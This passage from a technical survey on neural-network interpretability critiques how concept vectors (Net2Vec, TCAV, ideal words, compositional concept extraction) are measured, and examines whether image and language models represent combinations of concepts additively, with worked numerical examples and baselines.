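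In conv5, the last convolutional layer, segmentation scores peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification performance mostly levelled off by about 50 filters, and by about 15 for scenes. So the typical concept is spread over more than one filter but needs far fewer than all 256.

The exact peaks are less reliable. A vector over 256 filters can match one over 8 of them if its other 248 weights are zero, so the best attainable score cannot fall as filters are added. When the measured score falls, as it did for parts and materials, the fitting has either overfitted or failed to find good weights. A peak at 8 therefore reflects the training data and the difficulty of the task as well as how the network encodes the concept. Ranking filters by the size of their weights also distorts the peaks, because two near-duplicate filters can split one large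 weight and both rank too low to be selected.

The same reasoning applies to the concepts for which a combination of filters did worse than a single filter. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best filter.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
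| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

Fong and Vedaldi write that the combination falls short for around 10 per cent of concepts, and that for segmentation the share grows with depth. Ten per cent is a fair summary for classification, but for segmentation in conv5, the layer that most of the paper's other results come from, the share is 24.3 per cent, or about 166 of the 682 concepts.

Net2Vec traces the cases where a learned combination does worse than a single filter to two causes. Some concepts have only 10 to 100 training images, too few to fit 256 weights. Of 133 concepts that failed in conv5 classification, 103 had at most 20 positive examples. Other concepts fill less than 1 per cent of the image on average. A conv5 activation map has only 13 × 13 positions, so such an object covers fewer than two of them, and the size weighting makes each one count about a hundred times as much as a background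 position. Using one filter is the same as giving it a weight of 1 and every other filter 0, so a combination at least as good always exists, and training failed to find it. The failures are therefore problems with fitting, not evidence that single filters encode these concepts.

### Filters that serve several concepts

A distributed code also requires that one filter help with several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi counted how often each filter was the best one for a concept. Around 15 per cent of the filters in conv1 were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share were the best for at least 30 in classification. In most layers, many filters were never the best for any concept.

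However, a filter can be the best one for a concept without detecting it, because some filter has to score highest for every concept. One conv1 filter in the Fong and Vedaldi supplement is the best for 44 concepts, including bird feeders, the colour red, sofas and forklifts. Its IoU is above 0.04, the cut-off that Network Dissection uses for a detector, for only six of the 44, and it rounds to zero for forklifts.

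Better evidence comes from 13 filters in conv5 that each score above 0.15 for more than one concept, on both training and validation images. One responds to horses, sheep and cows, and seems to detect the torso of a grazing animal. Another responds to bicycles, steering wheels, labyrinths and paisley, which all have circular or swirling patterns. A third responds to washing machines and tunnels. Each of these filters could be said to represent several concepts, or a single concept missing from Broden's labels. The number of filters counted as shared therefore depends on the vocabulary, as does whether a filter is called "polysemantic".

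Fong and Vedaldi also repeated the comparison on other networks. Five were self-supervised AlexNets, which learn from a signal in the data itself, such as the sound that accompanies a video, instead of from human labels. In these, combinations scored five to six times as high as the best single filter, compared with two to four times in networks trained on labels. They conclude that self-supervised networks encode Broden's concepts in a more distributed way. This fits the idea that training on human categories makes single filters more likely to represent human concepts. But a ratio can also be high because the single-filter score is very low, so the larger gain does not mean that self-supervised networks encode the concepts better.

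### Arithmetic with concept vectors

Everything above concerns how a layer encodes one concept at a time. The only direct evidence in *Net2Vec* about combining concepts comes from adding and subtracting the vectors. Fong and Vedaldi scale each vector to length 1 and compare two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

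A concept vector's nearest neighbors depend on the task it was trained for. The nearest concepts to "dog" are "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73) for segmentation, but "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65) for classification, because a photograph of a dog usually contains a muzzle and paws. The similarity to "cat" partly reflects the training images, since the segmentation vector is never trained to reject a cat in a picture without a dog.

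Fong and Vedaldi then computed four sums from the conv5 segmentation vectors and listed the nearest concepts to each result:

| Sum | Nearest concepts |
|---|---|
| grass + blue − green | sky (0.17), patio (0.10), greenhouse (0.10) |
| grass − green | earth (0.22), path (0.21), brown (0.18) |
| tree − wood | plant (0.36), flower (0.29), brush (0.29) |
| person − torso | foot (0.12), hand (0.10), grass (0.09) |

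They read the top row as the analogy "grass is to green as sky is to blue." The lists are sensible, and "sky" would be unlikely to come first out of hundreds of concepts by pure luck. But the paper gives no chance baseline, and a cosine of 0.17 is low. The cosine between two random directions in 256 dimensions typically differs from zero by about 1/√256, or 0.06, and the largest of 682 such cosines would usually be just under 0.2. Real concept vectors are not random directions, so this comparison is only a rough guide, but it means that the size of the cosine is not evidence for the analogy. A proper baseline would apply the same sum to many randomly chosen sets of three concepts and have someone judge, without knowing which sets were random, how often the nearest concept makes sense.

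The list also has to leave out the words that went into the sum. If the vectors for grass, blue and green are roughly at right angles to each other, the result has a cosine of about 0.58 (1/√3) with "grass", so it is far closer to "grass" than to "sky".

The "blue" vector may also account for most of the result by itself. Many of the blue pixels in photographs are sky, so a detector for blue and a detector for sky will share weights. When Fong and Vedaldi sorted the segmentation vectors into 50 clusters, "blue" and "sky" landed in the same one, along with "white" and "cloud". Adding "blue" to almost anything might therefore move it towards "sky". The paper does not include the natural control, which is to add "blue" to unrelated concepts and check the results.

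Noise in the vectors is another problem, especially for concepts with few training images. A check used in *From Stories to Features* (2026) would help. The study built vectors for 1,036 concepts in three language models from stories that illustrate opposite poles, such as warmth and coldness. It then split each concept's stories in half, built a vector from each half, and used the cosine between the two to estimate how much the direction varies by chance. For every concept in all three models, the distance to the nearest other concept was more than 2.4 times the estimated noise. This was true even for concepts with vectors as similar as those for warmth and empathy, which had a cosine of 0.943 in one model. Without such a check on Net2Vec's vectors, we can't tell whether the gap between 0.17 for "sky" and 0.10 for "patio" would hold for a new sample of images.

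Even if the arithmetic passed all these checks, it would be weak evidence that the network composes concepts. For example, the eight-unit phrase book has one unit for every combination of three colours and three shapes except the blue circle. Its "red" vector has a 1 for each of the three red units, and its "square" vector has a 1 for each of the three square units. Their sum has a 2 for the red-square unit and a 1 for four others. The detector for red squares consists of the red-square unit alone, and its cosine with the sum is 2/√8, or 0.71. The detectors for the other combinations have cosines of 0.35 or 0. The sum of "red" and "square" is therefore closest to "red square", even though this layer does not compose concepts.

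This happens because the sum combines detectors. The detectors for "red" and "square" will both include any unit that responds to red squares, however the layer arranges its representations. Testing for a composed representation requires comparing the activations that red squares produce with those predicted from other red things and other squares. The sky example is even further from such a test, because a sky is not a combination of grass and blue. A test of composition would need pictures of blue grass.

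Later work has sometimes overstated what the table shows. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) cites the table for the claim that convolutional networks express concepts as combinations of others, such as tree as roughly wood plus green. In the table, "green" ranks fifth in the list for tree minus wood, with a cosine of 0.25.

The vectors are more useful for comparing networks. Filters in one network do not correspond to filters in another, but the pattern of similarities among concepts can be compared across networks. Fong and Vedaldi did this for 501 concepts and found that similarities among classification vectors matched those in word2vec and in WordNet, a dictionary organised by meaning, more closely than similarities among segmentation vectors did. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*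 (2025) describes Net2Vec as intended for this comparison of whole layers and unsuited to analysing single units.

### When one vector is not enough

Net2Vec fits one vector to all instances of a concept. If a network encodes nearby cars and distant cars differently, the fitted vector is a compromise between the two encodings, and the result doesn't reveal this. Mikriukov and colleagues address the problem with local concept embeddings (LoCE), which fit a separate vector for each image to distinguish the concept from that image's background. Clustering the vectors then shows whether they form one group or several.

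They tried this on six networks. In the two object detectors, which locate and label objects in a scene, the vectors for "car" fell into groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. The four networks that classify whole images had only the near and middle groups, perhaps because their training pictures mostly show one large object. Different concepts also overlapped. Cars, buses and trucks were hard to separate, partly because some vehicles were labelled inconsistently and partly because "truck" covers everything from vans to articulated lorries. Across the experiments, more than 20 per cent of a vector's immediate neighbours belonged to a different concept.

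Smolensky expected this kind of variation with context. Vectors fitted to single images can be used to look for it, but they exaggerate it. Each vector depends on the background as well as the object, so two identical cars on different streets can have different vectors. One image also supplies little data. A late layer may have several hundred filters and only a few hundred positions per image, so many vectors can fit equally well. When Mikriukov and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the pixel range, the correlation between the old and new vectors ranged from 0.47 to 0.85, depending on the network and layer. They also kept Net2Vec's loss, which omits the logarithms, and note that training with it can stop at poor weights.

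Averaging the vectors within a group gave segmentation scores equal to or slightly better than Net2Vec's. Averaging all the vectors for a concept gave lower scores, similar to those of Net2Vec restricted to 16 filters. This supports the idea that some concepts have several distinct directions, but the evidence is not entirely consistent. In a later comparison in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2025), the average of all the vectors did slightly better than Net2Vec, with a mean IoU of 0.48 against 0.45 in late layers.

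In that study, Schwalbe and colleagues mainly tested whether concept vectors rely on backgrounds. They cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto new scenes, and measured how the vectors' IoU changed for more than 50 concepts in seven networks. Compared with the average over all new backgrounds, the Net2Vec vectors for trains scored 33 per cent lower in front of machinery and 17 per cent higher in open country. Most concepts scored lower in front of machinery, perhaps because its busy texture makes any object hard to pick out.

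Schwalbe and colleagues put more emphasis on the danger of missing animals on roads, but their Net2Vec figures suggest that this effect is small. On roads, the IoU changed by −0.1 per cent for horses, +0.2 per cent for cows and +1.2 per cent for sheep. It dropped more on roads for objects such as boats (−10.9 per cent) and, oddly, street signs (−9.7 per cent).

A background effect can come from the images used to fit the vector or from the network itself. To separate the two, the researchers fitted new vectors to objects on random backgrounds. These vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the originals and did better on unfamiliar backgrounds, with little or no loss on the original photographs. So part of the bias came from the probe dataset and can be avoided. Any drop that remains with the new vectors is more likely to reflect how the network encodes the concept. The finding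 further weakens the evidence from Net2Vec's vector arithmetic, because the vectors for grass and sky were fitted to photographs in which the two often appear together.

### Information that is readable but unused

Even a perfect concept vector shows only that the concept can be read from a layer, not that the network uses it. In the six-pixel example, suppose the next layer adds A and B and ignores C. It then computes 1 for both pixel 4, which belongs to the concept, and pixel 5, which does not. The weights 2, 2 and −3 still separate these pixels perfectly, but the later layers can't use the difference because the sum removes it.

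Schwalbe and colleagues describe the extreme case of a network that merely copies its input. Its output would preserve everything a person can see in the picture, so a sufficiently powerful classifier could read any visible concept from it. Restricting the classifier to a weighted sum rules out most such trivial successes, but does not show that later layers compute the same sum.

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, developed a method that tries to measure use directly. It is called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To ask whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, it proceeds as follows:

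1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. A few dozen examples of the concept can be enough.
2. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from a layer's activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, *v*, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
3. For each picture of a zebra, compute *S = ∇h · v*, where *h* is the network's score for "zebra" and *∇h* is the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's activations. *S* is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move in the direction of stripes.
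4. Report the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. This is the TCAV score.

Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if neither set has a theme. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In two widely used image networks, they found that red mattered for classifying fire engines and stripes for classifying zebras.

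Unlike Net2Vec, TCAV uses a gradient from the network's own later layers. But a positive score requires only that the concept vector overlap with a direction the network uses. In the six-pixel example, the gradient of A + B is (1, 1, 0), and its dot product with the concept vector (2, 2, −3) is 4 at every pixel, although the next layer does not use C and has the same output for pixels 4 and 5. TCAV also counts only the sign of *S*, so a slight influence and a decisive one can get the same score.

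Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) show how this misleads in practice in *Explaining Explainability*. They generated pictures of simple objects with controlled colours, shapes and textures, and trained networks on several versions of the dataset. Every combination was equally common in one version, while triangles were the only red objects in another. The networks trained on these two versions both learned to recognise striped triangles, which are defined without reference to colour. Only stripes and triangles had high TCAV scores across several layers in the first network, but red also had a high score in the second.

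That network was probably not using red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles. Perfect accuracy doesn't rule out that it used red, since a network could treat red as surplus evidence and still make no mistakes. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the score to entanglement: the vector for "red" had picked up part of the direction for "triangle". When red and triangle always occurred together, their vectors were almost as similar to each other as each was to a refitted version of itself. Colours that exclude one another tended to have vectors pointing in opposite directions, so the vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green".

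Entanglement is a particular problem for studying composition. Researchers want to know whether a network represents "red" and "triangle" separately even when they occur together in its training data, which is exactly when a fitted vector mixes them. Pictures that show each concept without the other would help separate them, but the training data often lack these combinations.

The choice of layer also matters, and a result from a single layer is a poor basis for a claim about the whole network. Nicolson and colleagues prove that vectors in two layers can have the same effect on every input only if the computation between the layers is linear, apart from a possible periodic part whose period exactly matches the vector. Real networks are very unlikely to meet this condition. In one of their networks, the shape "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer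 and against it in the next, although classifiers could read shapes from both layers with over 93 per cent accuracy. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, stripes seemed to influence the classification of tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones. It was rare for a concept's influence on a class to be positive in half the layers and negative in the other half. This happened for 5.5 per cent of the tested pairs of concept and class in the artificial dataset and 2.1 per cent in ImageNet.

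The choice of pictures without the concept also has a large effect. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept activation vectors*, treat a CAV as a random quantity whose average and spread depend on both sets of examples. They point out that researchers choose the pictures without the concept rather arbitrarily, though the vector can depend on them strongly. Nicolson and colleagues saw this effect in a network that detects skin cancer. Their classifiers for medical concepts reached only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy when the contrasting pictures were random, and 60 to 75 per cent when doctors had labelled those pictures as lacking the concept. Some researchers avoid training a classifier. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a variant that subtracts the average activation of random samples from that of the concept's examples. The result describes how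 activity changes when the concept is present, which is closer to what a test of addition needs, but it still depends on the random samples and on whatever tends to accompany the concept.

Researchers continue to use these vectors to audit models. *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) applies them to systems that grade second-language speech, and measures how closely the gradient of the predicted grade aligns with each concept's direction. *ICON decomposition* (2026) lists two remaining weaknesses. The scores can shift substantially after small changes to the examples, and a concept's score includes the contribution of correlated concepts. The second weakness could seriously mislead an audit of speech grading. If speakers with a certain first language are less fluent in the data, a vector for that language will partly measure fluency, and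 a fair system could look biased.

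## Measuring whether a combination is the sum of its parts

Detectors add up correctly even for the eight-unit phrase book, so a test of composition has to use the activations themselves. The tester predicts the vector for a red square from vectors for its parts, then measures the distance between the prediction and the network's actual vector. This requires deciding where the vectors for the parts come from, how to combine them, and what error counts as small.

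### Tree reconstruction error

Andreas generalized this test as tree reconstruction error (TRE). TRE requires knowing in advance how each input breaks down into parts. Those parts can have parts of their own, which makes the breakdown a tree. For example, a scene splits into two objects, and each object splits into a colour and a shape.

1. Choose a distance *δ* between representations and an operation \* that combines two of them.
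2. Give every basic part *i*, such as "red", an unknown vector *η_i*.
3. Predict the representation of each input by combining the vectors of its parts in the order that the tree gives.
4. Adjust all the *η_i* together until the total distance between the predictions and the network's actual representations is as small as possible.
5. The distance that remains for an input *x* is *TRE(x)*. Its average over all inputs is the TRE of the dataset.

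If the operation is addition, the error for a red square is *δ(f(red square), η_red + η_square)*. The network never has to process "red" on its own, because step 4 searches for the best-fitting vector for "red".

An unrestricted operation would make this error zero for every network, because it could be a lookup table with one entry per combination. An operation with a few learned parameters is safer because the same parameters have to work for every combination, but a large learned function can still approximate a lookup table.

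Addition can fit trivially even though it has no parameters to tune. If the only red thing in the data is a square and the only square is red, any vector can be split into a "red" part and a "square" part. The test is informative only when parts recur in several combinations.

In one experiment, Andreas tested whether the error tracks human judgements of noun compounds. He trained 100-dimensional vectors for words and two-word phrases on 250 million words of news text, then computed the error with addition as the operation and cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) as *δ*. People had rated the compounds from 0 to 5 for how well their meaning follows from their words, with "gravy train" near the bottom and "graduate student" near the top. Compounds with larger errors tended to have lower ratings, but the rank correlation was only −0.34. Compounds with the smallest errors included "application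 form" and "polo shirt", and those with the largest included "lip service" and "nest egg".

Another of his experiments shows that the error can be small because the representations hardly distinguish one input from another. He trained networks to learn a visual concept, such as a green digit with a heavy stroke, from two example pictures, and tracked the error during training. The error started low, when the representations differed so little that there was almost nothing to predict, then rose, and then fell again.

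### Phrases in language models

The same problem affects an early test on language models. In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Liu and Neubig (2022) studied BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, which are very small by current standards. They took 823,000 phrases from a collection of English text annotated for grammar and split each one in two, for example into "green eggs" and "and ham". They ran each phrase and its two parts through the model separately, then tried to predict the phrase's vector from those of its parts.

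They compared several operations: plain addition, the left part alone, the right part alone, a weighted sum, a weighted sum plus a constant vector (an affine function), and a small neural network. The affine function usually did best on phrases outside its training data. For RoBERTa, the cosine between its prediction and the true vector was 0.9995 when a special token at the start of the input represented the phrase. This is weak evidence of composition, because using the left part's vector alone gave 0.9985. Nearly all the vectors in such a model point in almost the same direction, so any one of them is a good guess for any other.

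Liu and Neubig corrected for this by dividing the prediction's distance from the true phrase by its distance from a random phrase. A ratio of 0 is perfect and a ratio of 1 is no better than chance. The corrected figures for BERT, with each phrase represented by the average of its token vectors, were:

| Prediction | Error ratio |
|---|---|
| Left part alone | 0.81 |
| Plain addition | 0.39 |
| Right part alone | 0.22 |
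| Affine function of both parts | 0.21 |

The affine function barely improves on using the right part alone, which involves no composition, probably because the right part tends to contain most of the words, as in "in" plus "the marketplace". A phrase and its longer part have similar vectors under almost any scheme. The gap is wider in GPT-2, at 0.35 against 0.42, so the left part contributes something there.

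The scores also matched human judgement poorly. Liu and Neubig paired idioms with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, and three people rated how far each phrase's meaning follows from its parts. Across eight combinations of model and representation, the highest rank correlation between ratings and scores was 0.19, and five of the eight were within 0.05 of zero. Liu and Neubig controlled for frequency because common phrases tended to get higher ratings in earlier collections of compounds. Andreas used one of those collections, so some of his −0.34 correlation may be due to frequency.

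### Linear factorisation and how to measure it

Images with controlled properties allow a cleaner test, since the experimenter can produce every combination and each part recurs many times. The property to test for is linear factorisation. Suppose there are *k* concepts, such as colour, shape and size, and a combination *z* picks one value *z_i* for each. The representations factorise linearly if there is one vector for each concept value such that

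*u(z) = u(z_1) + u(z_2) + … + u(z_k)*

for every combination. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, proved that this is equivalent to a condition on differences: the step from one combination to another must not depend on whatever the two have in common, such as their colour. The phrase book fails this condition, which is a demanding one. With three colours and three shapes, nine vectors could span nine dimensions, but if they factorise they span at most five.

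The vectors for the parts are not unique, because one could add any vector to all the colours and subtract it from all the shapes without changing a single sum. Trager and colleagues remove this freedom by centring, which leads to a simple recipe:

1. Average the representations of all combinations to get the overall mean, *m*.
2. For each concept value, average everything that shares it. For "red", this is the mean over red squares, red circles and so on.
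3. Subtract *m* from each of these averages to get the centred vector for that value.
4. Predict each combination by adding the centred vectors of its values and then adding *m* back once.

For a red square, the prediction is *m + (m_red − m) + (m_square − m)*. Trager and colleagues proved that no other additive scheme has a smaller total squared error when every combination counts equally. The averaging requires a balanced set of combinations, because if most red things in the data were squares, the average for "red" would include much of "square".

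They applied the recipe to CLIP, a model that maps pictures and captions into one space so that a picture lies close to its caption. They call the resulting vectors "ideal words" because they differ from CLIP's vectors for the actual words. In the caption "a photo of a green house", for example, the word "house" affects what "green" means. They averaged over several colours and objects, then fed the sum of the vectors for "green" and "house" to an image generator, which drew green-coloured houses.

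Ideal words also worked as labels. On a dataset of objects in various states, the usual method of comparing each picture with captions for all 28,175 state-object pairs identified both the state and the object correctly for 7.7 per cent of pictures. Sums built from only 360 ideal words reached 11.5 per cent. On a dataset of shoes, the sums did slightly worse than the captions, at 10.8 against 12.4 per cent.

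However, classification is a lenient test of factorisation, because the sums can choose the same label as the original vectors even when those vectors are far from additive. Trager and colleagues showed that the labels will match whenever the best state for a picture does not depend on which object the caption names, and the best object does not depend on which state it names. The captions also share words, so some additive structure is likely from the start.

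Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, measure the fit directly with R-squared:

*R² = 1 − Σ‖u(z) − û(z)‖² / Σ‖u(z) − m‖²*

Here *û(z)* is the additive prediction and both sums run over all combinations. The score is 1 if every prediction is exact, and 0 if the predictions are no better than always guessing the overall mean.

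### A worked example with coloured shapes

Let *c* be 1 for red and −1 for blue, and let *s* be 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. Suppose a layer represents each object as (2*c*, *s*, *cs*). The first coordinate encodes colour and the second encodes shape. The third is an interaction term, which is 1 for red squares and blue circles and −1 for red circles and blue squares.

| Object | Representation | Additive prediction | Error |
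|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Red circle | (2, −1, −1) | (2, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Blue square | (−2, 1, −1) | (−2, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Blue circle | (−2, −1, 1) | (−2, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

The overall mean is zero. The average of the red objects is (2, 0, 0) and the average of the squares is (0, 1, 0), so the prediction in the top row is their sum. Each representation has a squared length of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and each error has a squared length of 1, so R² is 1 − 1/6, or 5/6.

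Much of that score comes from colour, because colour has the largest coordinate. Uselis and colleagues correct for such effects by whitening, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance. Here whitening halves the first coordinate, giving (*c*, *s*, *cs*). Each squared length is now 3, the error is still 1, and R² falls to 2/3. The correction is much larger in one of their constructed cases, where the representation has no information about the second of two concepts, yet R² is 0.991 because the first concept dominates the variance. Whitening lowers it to 0.564.

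A score of 5/6 looks good, and a linear probe can read both concepts perfectly from these four points, because the signs of the first and second coordinates give the colour and shape respectively. Suppose someone trains a maximum-margin probe, a standard choice, to read shape without the blue circle. This probe puts its boundary where the gap between the two classes is widest.

The probe's direction runs from the red circle, (2, −1, −1), to the nearest point on the line segment between the two squares, (2, 1, 1) and (−2, 1, −1). That point is a fifth of the way along the segment, at (1.2, 1, 0.6), so the direction is (−0.8, 2, 1.6). The boundary lies halfway between the red circle and that point, which makes the probe's score for an object (*x*, *y*, *z*) equal to −0.8*x* + 2*y* + 1.6*z* + 1.6. A positive score means "square". Both squares score 3.6 and the red circle scores −3.6, so the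 probe classifies all three correctly. The blue circle scores 1.6 − 2 + 1.6 + 1.6 = 2.8, so the probe classifies it as a square.

The third coordinate causes the mistake. Among the red training objects, it separates the square from the circle as well as the second coordinate does, so the probe gives it weight, but among blue objects the difference is reversed. Without the third coordinate, the probe's direction is (0, 2), and it classifies the blue circle as a circle. A probe trained on all four objects would also ignore the third coordinate. Whether the non-additive part of a representation is harmful therefore depends on how much weight later processing gives it, which R² does not measure.

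However, whitening magnifies small departures from additivity. If the third coordinate shrinks to half its size, the probe trained on three objects classifies the blue circle correctly and the plain R² rises to 0.95, but the whitened R² remains 2/3 because whitening scales the small coordinate back up. The whitened R² is exactly 2/3 for any four representations of two colours and two shapes that span three dimensions. The score can vary for larger sets of combinations, but whitening still magnifies small departures, so it is best to report R² both with and without whitening.

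A second measure is the angle between concepts. Uselis and colleagues take the centred vectors for the values of two concepts and average the absolute cosine over all pairs. If the result is 0, a change of colour does not move a representation along the direction that distinguishes shapes. In the example, the vectors for "red" and "square" are (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so their cosine is 0. This measure also misses the failure on the blue circle, because the vectors are averages and can be perpendicular even when the concepts interact, provided the interaction averages out.

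### Leaving a combination out, and choosing a baseline

The averages in the recipe include the combination they are used to predict. If the blue circle is left out, its additive prediction is blue square plus red circle minus red square, which is (−2, −1, −3). The true vector is (−2, −1, 1), so the error in the third coordinate rises from 1 to 4. Predicting combinations left out of the fit is a stricter test, and closer to what compositionality is supposed to provide.

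Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, ran this version on sentences. The sentences came from dialogues labelled with 47 concepts, such as location or film genre, in 90 combinations. They averaged the sentence vectors for each combination. They then left one combination out, fitted a vector for each concept to the other 89 averages, and predicted the missing average by adding the vectors for its concepts. As a baseline, they repeated everything with the labels shuffled.

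For SBERT, a version of BERT adapted to represent whole sentences, the mean cosine similarity between the predicted and true vectors was 0.776, compared with 0.487 when the labels were shuffled. The true vector was among the five nearest to the prediction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for shuffled labels. The concept vectors carry over to new combinations, though far from exactly.

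Guo and colleagues' study of BERT during training shows why the shuffled baseline is needed. Before training, the mean cosine was 0.988, higher than at any later stage, but it was also 0.988 with shuffled labels. The untrained network gave nearly the same vector to every sentence, so a sum fitted well even with the wrong labels.

Guo and colleagues' figures suggest that, relative to a shuffled baseline, almost all the growth in additive structure came in the first 20,000 training steps, though they conclude that it grows steadily during training. The cosine rose from 0.879 after 20,000 steps to 0.954 after two million, but the shuffled baseline also rose, from 0.772 to 0.909. Dividing the real cosine distance by the shuffled one, much as Liu and Neubig did, gives 0.98 for the untrained network, 0.53 after 20,000 steps and 0.51 after two million.

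In the retrieval test, the true combination was among the untrained network's five nearest 44 per cent of the time, the same rate as after a million training steps. Picking five of the 90 at random would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. The untrained vectors must therefore differ in small but systematic ways that are hard to see in the cosine, probably because sentences about the same concepts share words and even random weights preserve some of that overlap. An untrained network is thus a more demanding baseline than shuffled labels, because it shows how much additive structure the inputs supply before any learning.

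### Concepts extracted without labels

All these methods need labels for the concepts. Many interpretability methods instead extract concept vectors from a model's activations without labels, and people must then work out what each vector stands for. *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning* (Stein, Naik and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such vectors combine as well as averages over labelled examples do.

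They used CLIP's representations of pictures of single objects in three colours and three shapes, and of bird photographs labelled by colour and size. They also used a language model's representations of true and false statements on three topics. An example's score for a concept was the cosine between its representation and the concept's vector. Stein and colleagues then trained a linear model to detect a combination, such as "red sphere", from the scores for its parts. The results are in mean average precision, where 1 is perfect:

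| Source of the concept vectors | Coloured shapes | Birds | Statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averages over labelled examples | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| Clustering (ACE) | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Matrix factorisation (SemiNMF) | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

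The labelled averages did best on every dataset. The vectors from matrix factorisation detected single concepts well on the coloured shapes, with an average score of 0.907 where chance is 0.5, but they combined worse than those from any other extraction method in the table. A vector can therefore distinguish red things from other things and still be of little use for building a representation of "red sphere".

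Stein and colleagues noticed that the labelled averages for colours were roughly perpendicular to those for shapes, but those for two colours were not perpendicular to each other. Their method, compositional concept extraction (CCE), imposes this pattern. It looks for a small subspace in which the data form clear clusters, takes the cluster centres as the values of one concept, removes that subspace, and repeats the process on what remains. On the coloured shapes, it matched the labelled averages, with a score of 1.000. On birds and statements, it scored 0.648 and 0.545, no better than the best existing methods, although it was better at reconstructing the representations from their concepts. So the pattern helps most where the data consist of a few clean, independent properties.

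The experiment compares ways of finding concept vectors. The perfect score for labelled averages is not evidence that CLIP itself adds colours to shapes, because the phrase book would also score perfectly, for the same reason that its detectors add up correctly. A poor result from unlabelled vectors may be due to the extraction method, so it should not count against the network until someone has tried labelled averages.

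### How additive pretrained image models are

Uselis and colleagues applied R² and the cosine measure to three families of pretrained image models: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captioned pictures, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. They used three datasets that contain every combination of their labelled properties. dSprites has simple shapes that vary in six properties, including colour, size and position. MPI3D has photographs of real objects that vary in seven properties. PUG-Animal has computer-generated images that vary in animal, background, size and texture.

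A large model also encodes much that the labels do not cover, so before computing R², Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes for the labelled concepts, projected each representation onto the span of the probes' directions, and whitened the result. They computed the cosines on the original representations.

| Measure | Pretrained models | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whitened R² | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |
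| Mean absolute cosine across concepts | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 |
| Mean absolute cosine within a concept | 0.53–0.55 | not quoted |

Each pretrained model had a higher R² than the random baseline on every dataset. For the cosines, the baseline was an encoder with random weights. Training therefore makes the representations more additive and brings different concepts closer to perpendicular. Models trained with and without captions scored similarly, so exposure to language doesn't seem to be the main cause.

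The baseline for R² is surprisingly high, probably because the pictures themselves are partly additive and some of that additivity survives an encoder with random weights. The flexibility of the additive fit, which produced the 2/3 in the worked example, can't explain it. Even the smallest of the three datasets has 39,168 combinations and only 138 concept values, so vectors assigned to the combinations at random would have an R² of less than 0.01 before any projection. Whatever the cause, a pretrained model's 0.5 should be compared with that baseline, not with zero. The baseline and pretrained ranges overlap slightly, so a score of 0.42 would be uninformative without its dataset and baseline.

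The cosines across concepts are low but not negligible. Two random directions in 768 dimensions, a common size for these models, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03, so 0.09 to 0.12 is three or four times that. The within-concept figure is harder to interpret because it depends on how many values a concept has. With two values, the centred vectors are exact opposites and the absolute cosine is always 1. With three evenly spread values, it is 0.5. The within-concept figure mainly shows that vectors for the same concept are far more closely aligned than vectors for different concepts.

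If a model's whitened R² is about 0.5 and clearly beats the baseline, we can conclude that the model has vectors for properties such as colour and shape that contribute similarly across many combinations. This result rules out both exact linear factorisation and a pure phrase book, which would score close to zero on a large dataset. These datasets have one picture per combination, so the unexplained half cannot be variation among pictures of the same thing. Nearly all of it must be interaction between the labelled properties, such as a "square" vector that changes with the square's size or position, though whitening may exaggerate the size of this interaction.

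The R² score does not show where the interaction occurs. The interaction could be small in every combination or large in a few, and it could involve only position and size while colour and shape add almost perfectly. Computing R² for one pair of concepts at a time would help distinguish these cases. It would also help to pass the part of each representation that the sum does not explain through the probes, to see whether it is ever large enough to change a prediction.

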